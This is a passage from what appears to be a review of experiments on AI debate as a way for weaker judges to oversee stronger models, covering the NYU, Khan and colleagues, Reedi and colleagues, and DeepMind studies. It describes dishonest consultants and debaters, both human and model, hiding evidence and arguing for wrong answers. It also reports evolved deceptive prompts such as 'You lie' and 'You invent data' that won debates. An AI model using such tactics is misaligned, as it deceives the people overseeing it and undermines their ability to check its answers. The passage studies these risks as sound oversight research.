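| 60%, quotations and arguments | 72.8% → 72.2% | 20.4% → 20.7% | 6.8% → 7.1% |
| 75%, quotations only | 63.3% → 66.7% | 13.7% → 13.7% | 23.0% → 19.6% |
| 75%, quotations and arguments | 60.6% → 64.7% | 13.3% → 13.3% | 26.1% → 22.0% |

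At the 60% threshold, the replies changed almost nothing. At the 75% threshold, judges who read the replies gave 4.1 points more correct answers and no more wrong ones, but judges who saw only quotations also improved, by 3.4 points. The extra quotations, or a second look at the question, can therefore account for nearly all of the gain.

Judges did slightly worse with arguments at the lower threshold, where about 20% of their answers were wrong, compared with 17% without arguments. At the higher threshold, the difference disappeared. When Parrish and colleagues excluded abstentions, they found no significant effect of the arguments, the replies or the payment rule on accuracy, and no interaction between them. Their conclusion that debate is "potentially harmful" to accuracy is therefore based on a difference that could easily be due to chance.

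This is weaker evidence of no effect than the single-turn result. Parrish and colleagues again give no confidence intervals, and the degrees of freedom in one of their tests imply that it covered only 13 judges. A test that small could have missed a modest benefit, but the percentages don't suggest a large one.

### Why the arguments added so little

Poor writing probably doesn't explain why the debates failed to help readers. Members of the team reread the stories for four passages and scored the arguments from 1 to 10, based on whether they could think of a better one. All four types of argument averaged above 7. Replies supporting the correct answer scored highest, at 7.9, and replies supporting the wrong answer scored lowest, at 7.1. The raters also found that 90% of replies on the correct side and 85% on the wrong side clearly addressed the argument they were meant to attack.

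Parrish and colleagues thought the type of question mattered more. When one answer was plainly false, the honest writer could point to a fact in the story, while the liar had to distort something. On questions about a story's mood or meaning, the writers were more evenly matched because both answers could be partly right, with one merely better or more complete. Several raters thought such questions were debatable. Short arguments suit these questions poorly, because a reader's sense of a story's mood can come from many small cues that three quotations don't convey.

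The format also lacked much of what is supposed to make debate work. The two-turn experiment reused opening arguments from the single-turn one, whose writers had not expected a reply and so had no reason to avoid claims that a reply could expose. Nobody had to answer the replies either, so the writer who inferred bounty hunters from "context clues" never had to deal with the quotation about examining the passengers. Michael and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Parrish's, later argued that the pressure not to lie lasts only if a debate can always go another round.

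A second turn may not help much by itself, though. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates between language models trained to debate. This suggests that one more turn would not have been enough to make the NYU debates helpful, but it doesn't settle what a longer exchange between people would do.

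Another limitation was that judges could check the story themselves. With the story alone, they were right about two-thirds of the time, and Michael and colleagues suspect the judges learned more from skimming it than from the arguments. Access to the text can't be the whole explanation, because help can greatly improve hurried readers' accuracy. In the trial by Bowman and colleagues described earlier, people with five minutes per QuALITY question scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with a chat assistant. They chose from four options instead of two, so their scores aren't comparable with the NYU ones.

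Bowman's participants could ask questions, and they said the most reliable approach was to ask the assistant for a quotation containing the answer, which they could then check. The NYU judges could not ask questions, so a judge who wondered where the story identified the ship's masters could not request the passage. The experiments also differed because Bowman's assistant, although it made mistakes, was meant to help and had not been told to defend a wrong answer.

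Quotations seem to matter more to judges than arguments, even when the judges can't see the story. After one of the human-judge experiments by Khan and colleagues, 81% of the judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotes. If people generally judge these debates this way, arguments are most likely to help when the judge cannot get the evidence any other way.

### What the null results rule out

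The two experiments refute the idea that a hurried reader needs only a short case for each side to pick out the truth. The evidence against it is strongest for a single exchange of arguments added to well-chosen quotations. Adding one round of written replies did not help readers either, though the evidence for this is thinner.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is about debaters who have trained by self-play and can keep responding to each other. The NYU debaters were freelance writers working separately for a small bonus, so the results provide almost no evidence about optimal play in long debates. The results also don't show that people can't benefit from debate at all. Human judges benefited substantially from it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

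The NYU experiments also never gave judges one-sided advice, so they can't show whether two opposing arguments are better than one. Si, Goyal and colleagues made that comparison on a different task in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). They asked 80 crowdworkers, 16 per condition, to check claims against evidence from Wikipedia. Some read ChatGPT's explanation of why a claim was true or false. Others read two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, which the researchers likened to a single-turn debate.

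| Judge sees | ChatGPT's own verdict right | ChatGPT's own verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages only | 79% | 54% |

Hearing both sides made people much less likely to accept ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, but it also made them doubt its correct ones. Since ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, people's overall accuracy with the two-sided version works out to roughly 69%, below the 74% that Si and colleagues measured with a single explanation. The two-sided version didn't beat the Wikipedia passages either. This is the same trade-off as in the earlier consultancy example, here observed in real people.

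ChatGPT argued poorly, however. In about 27% of the reasons people gave for their decisions, they said that both explanations supported the same answer. Judging is easy when one side concedes, but a capable liar would not concede. For its next experiment, the NYU group used practised human debaters, hid the story from the judge, and let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop.

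## New York University, 2023: longer debates with practised debaters

The NYU group's next experiment had a better result. Human judges were right in 84% of debates between people, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which they heard from a single adviser. Michael and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration that debate helps judges find the truth on a realistic task. They ran pilots in autumn 2022 and collected their data between February and August 2023. They kept the QuALITY stories but changed most of the design:

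| | 2022 experiments | 2023 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | Full text for a limited time | Only what the debaters quote |
| Length | One or two written turns | As many rounds as the judge wants |
| Questions from the judge | None | Allowed in every round |
| Debaters | Freelance writers working separately | Mostly competitive debaters who answer each other |
| Judges | Online workers and freelancers | The same people who debate |
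| Comparison | The story, with or without quotations | One adviser, right half the time |

### A judge who asks questions and decides when to stop

The judge began each debate by giving a probability estimate. Both debaters then wrote their first speeches without seeing each other's, so that neither could frame the question for the other. After that they took turns, and the judge replied to each round with questions and an updated probability that the debaters could see. The software withheld each round's speeches until both debaters had finished, because liars often took longer and the delay might have revealed who was lying.

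In some pilot debates, the judge asked no questions and the debate ended when both debaters agreed to stop. Judges' basic misunderstandings went uncorrected, and debaters repeated the same points. Honest debaters also tended to stop too early, apparently because they had read the story and overestimated how convincing their case would be to someone who hadn't.

In the main experiment, the judge chose when to stop and received a score of

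log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Certainty in the right answer scores 0 before the deduction for length, while 99% confidence in the wrong answer scores about −6.6. Judges therefore do best on average by reporting what they really believe. For a judge who is 90% sure, another round is worth its cost if it is likely to raise that confidence by about two percentage points.

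Debaters' scores depended on the probability the judge gave to their answer, and determined their places on a leaderboard. Longer debates did not lower these scores, because a penalty for length would have encouraged losing debaters to give up quickly. The researchers paid judges by the hour, regardless of performance.

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on NYU's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. The researchers used human debaters because they wanted the strongest available. Samuel Bowman, one of the researchers, said in his 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that law students would have done just as well, but the debaters were easy to hire.

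### Why the comparison was a single adviser

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to test whether an opponent adds anything beyond the evidence a single adviser would quote. They let the consultant write and quote twice as much per round as each debater.

They also meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF. In both, a person evaluates claims from a single source that knows more and may not be reliable. A dishonest consultant misleads the judge on purpose, whereas an RLHF-trained model may do so merely because misleading answers earned good ratings. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of human judges, groups consultancy with setups that can produce automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated adviser too much.

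A consultant can't win by refusing to answer questions, because the judge knows which answer the consultant is defending and silence would suggest that it is wrong. A careful judge can also get useful evidence from a consultant who is lying. One question was about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", someone whose body doctors have adapted to life on another planet. The consultant defended the wrong answer, superhuman powers, when the right one was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences.

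Numbers on each quotation showed its position in the story, so the judge could see where the consultant had skipped text. When the judge asked for one missing passage, the consultant quoted the words on both sides of the important clause and left the clause out. The judge insisted on the full passage, which read "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling." After nine speeches from the consultant, the judge gave the right answer a final probability of 90%. Michael and colleagues call this outcome atypical.

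### Accuracy, confidence and length

The researchers collected 413 sessions, including some in which OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant. All the judges were people.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 | −1.24 |
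| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 | −1.16 |

The 10-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Judges reached the correct verdict in 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies. One more correct verdict in consultancy would have raised the p-value to about 0.07. The true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. Michael and colleagues didn't correct for making several comparisons, although this was the one they had predicted would show a difference.

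That calculation also treats the sessions as independent, although many shared a story, a question or a judge. A second analysis allowed for differences between judges and gave almost the same result (p = 0.049). In that analysis, the odds of a correct verdict were about half as high in consultancy as in debate. The evidence favours debate but is too limited to establish by how much.

Judges were also better calibrated in debate than in consultancy. The researchers grouped final verdicts by confidence, in bands 10 percentage points wide, and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The average gap was 11 points in human debate and 17 in human consultancy. Judges were still overconfident when most certain. In human debates where they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

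Because of those confident mistakes, debate judges scored only slightly better on average than if they had stopped immediately at 50%, and consultancy judges scored worse. The deduction for extra rounds, which Michael and colleagues blame for the poor consultancy score, does not fully explain it. Four rounds deduct at most 0.2 points, and adding that back leaves an average of about −1.04, still below the −1 for having no opinion. Consultancy judges usually picked the right answer, but their stated probabilities were no more useful than answering 50% every time.

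Debates were 68% as long as consultancies when measured in rounds, but debaters wrote more per round, so the total amount of argument was closer to 90% as long. The difference in quoted evidence was larger, with debaters quoting about 3.5% of the story on average and consultants 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant needs more quotations because nobody is there to challenge a false claim, whereas in debate a claim becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it.

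### Honest and dishonest advisers, human and GPT-4

The weakness of human consultancy was almost entirely in the sessions with dishonest consultants:

| | Human | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant defends the right answer | about 88% | 74% |
| Consultant defends the wrong answer | 60% | 87% |
| Debate | 84% | 78% |

The 88% is an estimate from the overall figure, assuming that half the consultants were honest. Judges seem to have done slightly better with an honest consultant than with two debaters, and much worse with a dishonest one. These rates are noisy, but if they stayed the same, judges would do as well with consultancy as with debate once consultants were right in about six cases out of seven.

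With GPT-4, debate had no advantage over consultancy, and judges did better when the consultant was dishonest than when it was honest. GPT-4 was often bad at arguing for the wrong answer. Judges learned to ask it for a summary of the whole story or for the case for the other answer, and its replies sometimes revealed that it was being dishonest. An honest consultant made no such slips, so judges could never be quite sure that it was honest.

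GPT-4 debated worse than the human debaters. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as they did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. On a five-point scale for how well debaters answered each other's arguments, judges gave GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and people 2.5.

The researchers gave GPT-4 a question about Pashkov, a Russian agent who sells arms to some Cubans. Both debaters kept returning to the same line about causing a disturbance near the United States. The debater defending the wrong answer also brought up the invoice planted in the stolen car, which was the best evidence for the other side. The judge eventually wrote "circular at this point" and ended the debate with 65% probability on the right answer.

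Michael and colleagues conclude that debate helps once debaters are skilled enough. When people replaced GPT-4 as debaters and consultants, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. If that pattern continues, debate would become more valuable as AI systems improve, and relying on a single adviser would become more dangerous.

The data barely support this pattern, although it makes sense. Neither change is statistically significant on its own. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 10 points with people and −2 with GPT-4, a difference of 12 points with a margin of error of about 16. In the analysis that adjusted for differences between judges, GPT-4 consultancy did as well as human debate.

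People and GPT-4 also differ in more than skill. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, which may have made it an unusually poor liar, and that a better prompt might have produced better arguments. A clean test would vary only the skill of one kind of debater. The 2024 experiments with stronger model debaters came closer to this.

### Debates that the wrong side won

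The researchers reread every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled what had gone wrong, often with several labels for one session. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. The main problems were:

| Problem | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side left out important evidence | 11 | 5 |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 | 5 |
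| Dishonest side exploited a false intuition | 7 | 6 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 | 2 |
| Honest side didn't answer the opponent | 5 | 0 |
| Judge misread the question | 4 | 1 |
| Question was faulty | 3 | 1 |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | n/a | 13 |

One judge who stopped too early was deciding whether Robert, an artificial superhuman, feels anything about killing a man called Peter. The honest debater quoted a line in which a tear runs down Robert's cheek. The dishonest debater quoted Robert calling himself a being of logic. The judge found the honest case weak and ended the debate after one round, giving the wrong answer a 70% probability, so the honest debater had no chance to reply.

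In another debate, the honest debater lost because they lied. The question was whether Perat, an enemy officer, trusted a woman called Evelyn because she had fooled him, and the correct answer was yes. The honest debater falsely claimed that a different woman had shot Evelyn's father, and the opponent responded with quotations that put only Perat and Evelyn on the balcony where the shot was fired. The judge rightly doubted the claim, but went from 75% confidence in the right answer after the second round to 99% in the wrong one.

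Michael and colleagues asked judges only to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. They dropped the 2018 proposal's rule that a judge should automatically vote against a debater caught lying, because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. Judges still usually turned sharply against anyone caught in an obvious lie.

Michael and colleagues think that many of the debate errors could be fixed. In a third of them, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, and a rule requiring another round would prevent that. They also expect better debaters to leave out less evidence. Consultancy errors look harder to fix, because about half came from consultants hiding evidence, and more skilled consultants would presumably hide it better.

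The differences between judges give some support to this. The two best, both members of the research team, were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and every judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. However, the participants had practised several hours a week for months and had discussed their mistakes in regular feedback sessions. Bowman said that judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions, and he saw no easy way to make them really reliable.

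The error analysis also makes it easier to find mistakes by honest debaters than by dishonest ones. Someone who knows the story and the answer can see what an honest debater should have quoted, but it is much harder to think of a better lie and guess whether a judge would have believed it. Michael and colleagues admit that they can't rule out strong dishonest strategies that their debaters never found. If such strategies exist, the 84% accuracy is partly due to dishonest debaters arguing less well than they could have. More skilled debaters would also lie better, so fixing the honest side's mistakes wouldn't necessarily raise accuracy.

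OpenAI's team couldn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, but it wasn't significant in these debates. The NYU researchers labelled only one losing debate as confusing. This is only mildly encouraging, because claims about a story are easier to check than steps in a physics argument.

### What could explain the improvement

The 2022 and 2023 experiments differed in too many ways to show that longer debates work where short ones fail. Michael and colleagues suggest that unlimited rounds, the judge's questions and the hidden story all contributed to the 2023 result. They changed all of these at once, along with the debaters and the judges, and ran no version that changed only one. The questions also differed somewhat, because the 2023 set left out those that readers had been able to answer from a sentence or two of context.

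Parrish and colleagues found that arguments added nothing detectable to well-chosen quotations. The 2023 experiment didn't retest this finding, because it had no condition in which judges saw only quotations. Perhaps opponents help mainly by making sure the judge sees quotations from both sides, and the arguments around those quotations still matter little.

All the judges had argued for wrong answers themselves and knew the usual tricks, so untrained judges might do worse. Six of the 19 participants were researchers on the project. Like the other judges, they didn't know the correct answers, but they could see whether they were judging a debate or a consultancy. Timing may also have affected the comparison, because the group started collecting debates in February and developed consultancy only in June. Judges had more practice with debate, which could have widened the gap, but by June they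 were also better at judging in general, which could have narrowed it.

The results come from one set of science-fiction stories, about which judges had no prior opinion. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gave the single domain as a caveat but argued that the results favour using debate for hard tasks once models are strong enough.

Later researchers tested one possible explanation, that judges benefit from hearing both sides even if the debaters never respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* added double consultancy, in which a judge reads the cases of two consultants who can't see each other's arguments. On QuALITY questions with a language model as judge, this closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. This suggests hearing the other side matters more than rebuttal,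 at least in two-turn debates.

Preliminary results on programming problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggest the opposite. Adding a second consultant did not detectably help a larger judge model and made a smaller one significantly worse. Neither study used human judges who could ask questions, so it is still unknown how much of the 10-point advantage at NYU came from the debaters' replies to each other.

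## University College London, Anthropic and partners, 2024: more persuasive model debaters

The NYU group had found no advantage in debates between copies of GPT-4, which argued poorly. Khan and colleagues, from University College London, Anthropic and several smaller organisations, tested whether more persuasive model debaters would help judges more. They kept the QuALITY science-fiction stories, hid them from the judge, and looked for ways to make existing models more persuasive without training them. Human judges who read the debates were right 88% of the time, and model judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. The paper came out in February 2024 and won a Best Paper award that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

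### Choosing the best of sixteen arguments

Each debate had three rounds. The two debaters wrote at the same time in each round, so neither had the last word. They were instructed to make their case in the first round, attack their opponent's in the second and defend their own in the third. Before each argument, the debater wrote private notes, including a list of quotations it might use.

The main way of making debaters more persuasive was best-of-N sampling:

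1. The debater model writes N different arguments for its assigned answer. N was 16 in the main human experiment.
2. Software checks the quotations in each argument.
3. Another model, called the preference model, reads each argument as a judge would, without the story. The opponent hasn't written anything for this round yet, so a placeholder says only that the opponent's answer is best.
4. The argument that makes the preference model most confident in the debater's answer goes into the debate.

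One debate was about how a narrator regards Ildwar Gorb, who claims to come from another planet. In two of the candidate arguments, the debater claimed that the narrator distrusts Gorb. The preference model's scores correspond to a 99.98% chance of favoring one and a 95.4% chance of favoring the other, so the debater used the higher-scoring argument.

Some debaters also revised their arguments. A critic model that could see the story wrote several critiques, a preference model picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote the argument. Revision helped less than best-of-N for the same number of model calls. It also led to more concessions, because some critiques included improvements that a debater defending a wrong answer couldn't make.

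The software checked each quotation by looking for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled it verified or unverified. Early model judges gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones. Khan and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions and tested them by changing one side's labels to "unverified" in finished debates. With the new instructions, that side lost more often.

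Model judges also preferred longer arguments, even when they were worse, so the researchers discarded arguments outside a range of 70 to 150 words where they could. Swapping the positions of the two answers could change a model judge's verdict, so each model judge read every debate in both orders.

### Rating the debaters

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness without using the answer key, by calculating each debater's win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks the answer it defends. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers in between. A debater that gives up whenever it has the wrong answer makes the judge look very accurate, but giving up lowers the debater's win rate.

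Twenty debaters entered a tournament. They were versions of four models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3) with different amounts of sampling and critique. Each met four opponents of roughly similar strength on 291 questions. The researchers turned the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which

expected win rate of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

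where *R* is a debater's rating. Averaged over three model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had −60. A gap of 201 points means that GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of their debates.

Each debater also received separate ratings for arguing for right answers and wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings. The researchers then had two copies of the same debater argue against each other on 400 new questions. Judges were more accurate when the debater had a higher rating.

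These findings are closely connected because, when two copies of a debater meet, the judge is right exactly when the copy arguing for the right answer wins. Under the Elo formula, 76% judge accuracy corresponds to a gap of about 200 points between the debater's ratings for right and wrong answers. The debates between copies therefore mainly show that the pattern also holds on new questions.

Much of the spread in ratings came from the choice of model. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 arguments beat the version choosing from four in only 53% of debates, while GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 32 beat GPT-3.5-Turbo choosing from eight in 82%. A stronger model is probably better at both finding the right passage and persuading, so the overall trend can't separate persuasiveness from general ability. However, accuracy also rose when the researchers varied only the number of samples,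 which is better evidence that selecting for persuasion helps.

### Accuracy with model and human judges

| What the judge has | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Interactive debate | Lower than debate | 88% |
| Full story | 92.5% | Not tested |

In consultancy, the model judge did little better than the 50% it would have scored by always accepting the consultant's answer. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the judge's unaided score and its score with the full story. Earlier readers had scored 89% on QuALITY's HARD questions. Khan and colleagues used that figure as a minimum estimate of the ceiling for people, because they had kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time got right.

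The researchers recruited 30 people through an annotation company and kept 21, chosen by how often they agreed with other judges and how well they explained their decisions. They didn't use accuracy, because real supervisors of superhuman systems wouldn't have an answer key. In the main test, the judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions and received no feedback. Each question has about 20 judgements, so the results depend more on the choice of questions than a reader might assume from the total. The unaided score of 60% came from a separate run with 24 questions. Differences in question difficulty could explain some of the 28-point gain over that score, but are unlikely to explain most of it.

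Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) or commented between rounds (p = 0.048). As at NYU, dishonest consultants caused most of the errors. In 74% of wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of the consultant. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater chose poor quotations, which happened in 67% of wrong verdicts. Khan and colleagues concluded that better debaters could raise accuracy further.

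Letting human judges comment didn't make them more accurate. The NYU researchers had suggested that their longer debates worked partly because of the judge's questions. This result counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Khan's judges could comment only twice and were questioning models rather than skilled people.

The human judges were better calibrated in debate than in consultancy, and in debate they were underconfident. In the non-interactive debates, they had at least 75% confidence in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. The remaining verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time, although the judges had less than 75% confidence in them. Judges at NYU had been overconfident when they were most certain. Part of the difference may come from Khan's interface, which capped confidence at 95%. Model judges were overconfident in every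 setup.

Combining the verdicts of up to six people on the same question raised debate accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Each person read a newly generated debate, so this could compensate for a bad debate as well as a careless judge.

A small rerun of the released code supports the basic result. Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, used GPT-4-Turbo in every role, with no selection for persuasiveness, on 40 questions. The judge was right on 33 with debate, 16 without help and 34 with the full story. Honest consultants led it to the right answer on 39 questions, but it got only 13 right with dishonest ones, an average of 65%. (Fleming's table gives 57.5%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

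### Why persuasive consultants misled judges

In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as selection made the consultants more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for right answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers.

In Fleming's data, the judge already believed honest consultants on 39 of 40 questions, so a more persuasive consultant could improve almost only by lying more convincingly. A consultant who always convinced the judge would bring accuracy down to exactly 50%. In debate, one debater's win is the other's loss, so both can become more persuasive without pushing the judge's accuracy towards 50%.

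The trend in debate is less certain for human judges. Khan and colleagues gave people debates between weaker models on 32 questions, and people judged these less accurately than debates between GPT-4-Turbo debaters. But they were about equally accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose ratings were 139 points apart. GPT-4-Turbo was rated only 62 points above Claude 2.1. The ratings came from model judges, and people may find different arguments persuasive.

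### How far the results support the 2018 claim

The honest side's advantage grew with the debaters' skill, which fits the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim were false, skilled debaters might win at least as often with wrong answers as with right ones. Khan and colleagues call the result weak evidence, because the 2018 claim is about debaters who play as well as possible.

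It is also unclear how much refutation contributed to the honest side's advantage. Khan and colleagues tested a condition missing from the 2023 NYU experiment, in which the judge saw only the quotations. GPT-4-Turbo judged much more accurately with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, and least accurately with arguments alone. The arguments therefore helped the dishonest side more, but the researchers kept the arguments because they made debates more natural to read. In NYU's 2022 experiment, people had also done slightly worse when arguments accompanied the quotations.

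Stronger debaters also used longer quotations and fewer fake ones. Some of what the tournament measured as persuasiveness may have been skill at choosing evidence.

Extra rounds didn't help model judges either. They were most accurate after one or two rounds, and in a one-round debate neither side can reply to the other. The preference model scored the honest side as more convincing in later rounds and the dishonest side as less so, which is some evidence that replies help, but the judge did not become more accurate. The experiment gives good evidence that true answers are easier to support with genuine quotations from a story, but much weaker evidence that opponents can expose lies.

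Assigning sides may also have helped the honest debater. Models trained with RLHF often conceded when assigned a wrong answer, though Khan and colleagues reduced this by writing careful instructions and using the most plausible wrong answers. Even without conceding, a model may argue less well for an answer it doesn't believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured models' beliefs before assigning sides and found that they persuaded judges more often when defending what they already believed. Since GPT-4-Turbo got 92.5% of the questions right when it could read the story, the debater with the right answer was usually defending its own view. A model that had learned to deceive might defend wrong answers more convincingly than these models did.

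Evidence from human persuaders suggests that belief isn't the whole explanation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people arguing for the truth succeeded 57% of the time when they had first answered the question incorrectly, and 55% when they had answered it correctly. Arguing for the truth gave human persuaders a significant advantage but gave none to language models, which were more persuasive overall. This suggests that the advantage of truth may shrink as AI becomes more persuasive. Khan found the opposite trend for debaters but a similar one for consultants. The difference from debaters may be because the persuaders in this study had no opponent.

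### Sixteen samples and a hidden story

Best-of-16 is a mild form of optimisation. If a model uses a deceptive trick in one argument out of 10,000, the chance of seeing it among 16 samples is about 0.16%. Training could make the trick common if it won debates. Dan Valentine, one of the researchers, argued in an online discussion that best-of-N is a reasonable approximation of moderate reinforcement learning, but agreed that real training would apply much more optimisation pressure. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later found that judges also became more accurate as training improved the debaters.

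Accuracy rose more when GPT-4-Turbo was both the preference model and the judge than when GPT-4-Base, a version without chat training, selected the arguments. Using the same model to select and judge arguments therefore did no visible harm at this scale, though stronger optimisation could still find arguments that exploit the judge's mistakes.

Hiding the story from the judge may be the experiment's most important limitation. Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate and judge questions from ten benchmarks without hiding anything from the judge. Debate beat other ways of using the models on only one, TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. GPT-4 debaters also failed to help Claude 2, a weaker judge, on a broad set of exam questions. On graduate-level science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to make a persuasive case. Valentine didn't consider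 these failures strong evidence against debate, because the team had tried for only a few weeks and had trained no models. But he pointed out that they had tested the link between ratings and accuracy only on QuALITY.

Irving raised the same issue in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, asking in what way debaters are supposed to be better than the judge. Google DeepMind and others soon ran larger tests in which the debaters' advantage was better reasoning rather than access to a text they could quote.

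### Evolving debate prompts, 2025

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) improved debaters by changing their instructions. The researchers started with 35 short prompts, five in each of seven styles, including rationality, authority and deception. The deceptive prompts included "You lie" and "You invent data". In each of 20 generations, debaters using these prompts competed in debates about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. The researchers then dropped the lower-rated half of each style, and a language model wrote new prompts based on the rest. For one style, "inept persuasion", they kept the worst prompts instead, to check that selection was working. Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters played every role.

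Reedi and colleagues wanted to know whether selecting for persuasion works better than selecting for truth. In the persuasion runs, a prompt's rating depended on how often it won. In the truth runs, they rated pairs of prompts by how often the judge reached the right answer, which requires an answer key. They then took the 15 highest-rated entries from each run and compared judge accuracy on the questions used for selection with accuracy on new ones. The table gives the drop in percentage points, with negative numbers where accuracy was higher on the new questions:

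| Questions used for selection | 7B: persuasion / truth | 32B: persuasion / truth | 72B: persuasion / truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

In ten of the twelve comparisons, accuracy dropped less on new questions for prompts selected for persuasion than for prompts selected for truth. The headline result, an advantage of 13.94 points for persuasion, comes from the smallest model and only three questions. Prompts selected for correct answers to three questions are likely to do worse on new ones. With 100 questions, persuasion was ahead by 0.6 points for the smallest model and 3.2 for the largest, and behind by 1.6 for the middle one. Prompts selected for truth often scored higher on the original questions, so a smaller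 drop doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy on new ones. Reedi and colleagues report that persuasion frequently matched or beat truth on new questions as well.

The study also found the same link as Khan's between persuasiveness and accuracy. With the smallest model and ten questions, judges were more accurate when debaters used higher-rated prompts (r = 0.89). But this calculation included the deliberately inept prompts, which probably inflated the correlation. The wrong answers were also easier to beat than Khan's, because Reedi and colleagues used whichever option came next in the dataset instead of the most plausible one.

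The judge's instructions did not mention verified quotations, so debaters had more freedom to make things up. In an example run with the smallest model and 100 questions, rational prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues warn that selecting for persuasion alone can reward deception. By the final generation, one of their deceptive prompts told the debater to pose as the undisputed authority and stress an overwhelming consensus among experts.

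## Google DeepMind and successors, 2024–2026: judges who see the whole problem

Khan and colleagues had good results when judges couldn't see the story, but mostly poor ones in brief trials where judges saw everything. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger comparison, using nine tasks with 128 questions each and about five million calls to language models. In six of the tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On these tasks debate still beat consultancy with randomly assigned sides, but judges did about as well when they answered the questions on their own.

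Kenton and colleagues considered hiding the story from judges an artificial handicap. Future AI systems will probably surpass people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, and showing people the same documents won't close that gap. They also noted that extra rounds hadn't helped Khan's judges on QuALITY, so the task may offer little reward for exposing an opponent's mistakes, which is supposed to be a main strength of debate. Verified quotations seemed to help Khan's judges more than arguments did, they added, and a person supervising a superhuman system may have no comparable way to check its claims.

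### Nine tasks and four judges

| Type of task | Questions | Debaters' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY stories; yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles (BoolQ); graduate-level science questions (GPQA) with an expert's explanation as the text | Only they can read the text |
| Closed | School and college exams (MMLU); common misconceptions (TruthfulQA); logic (PrOntoQA); school mathematics (GSM8K); GPQA without the explanation | Greater skill or knowledge |
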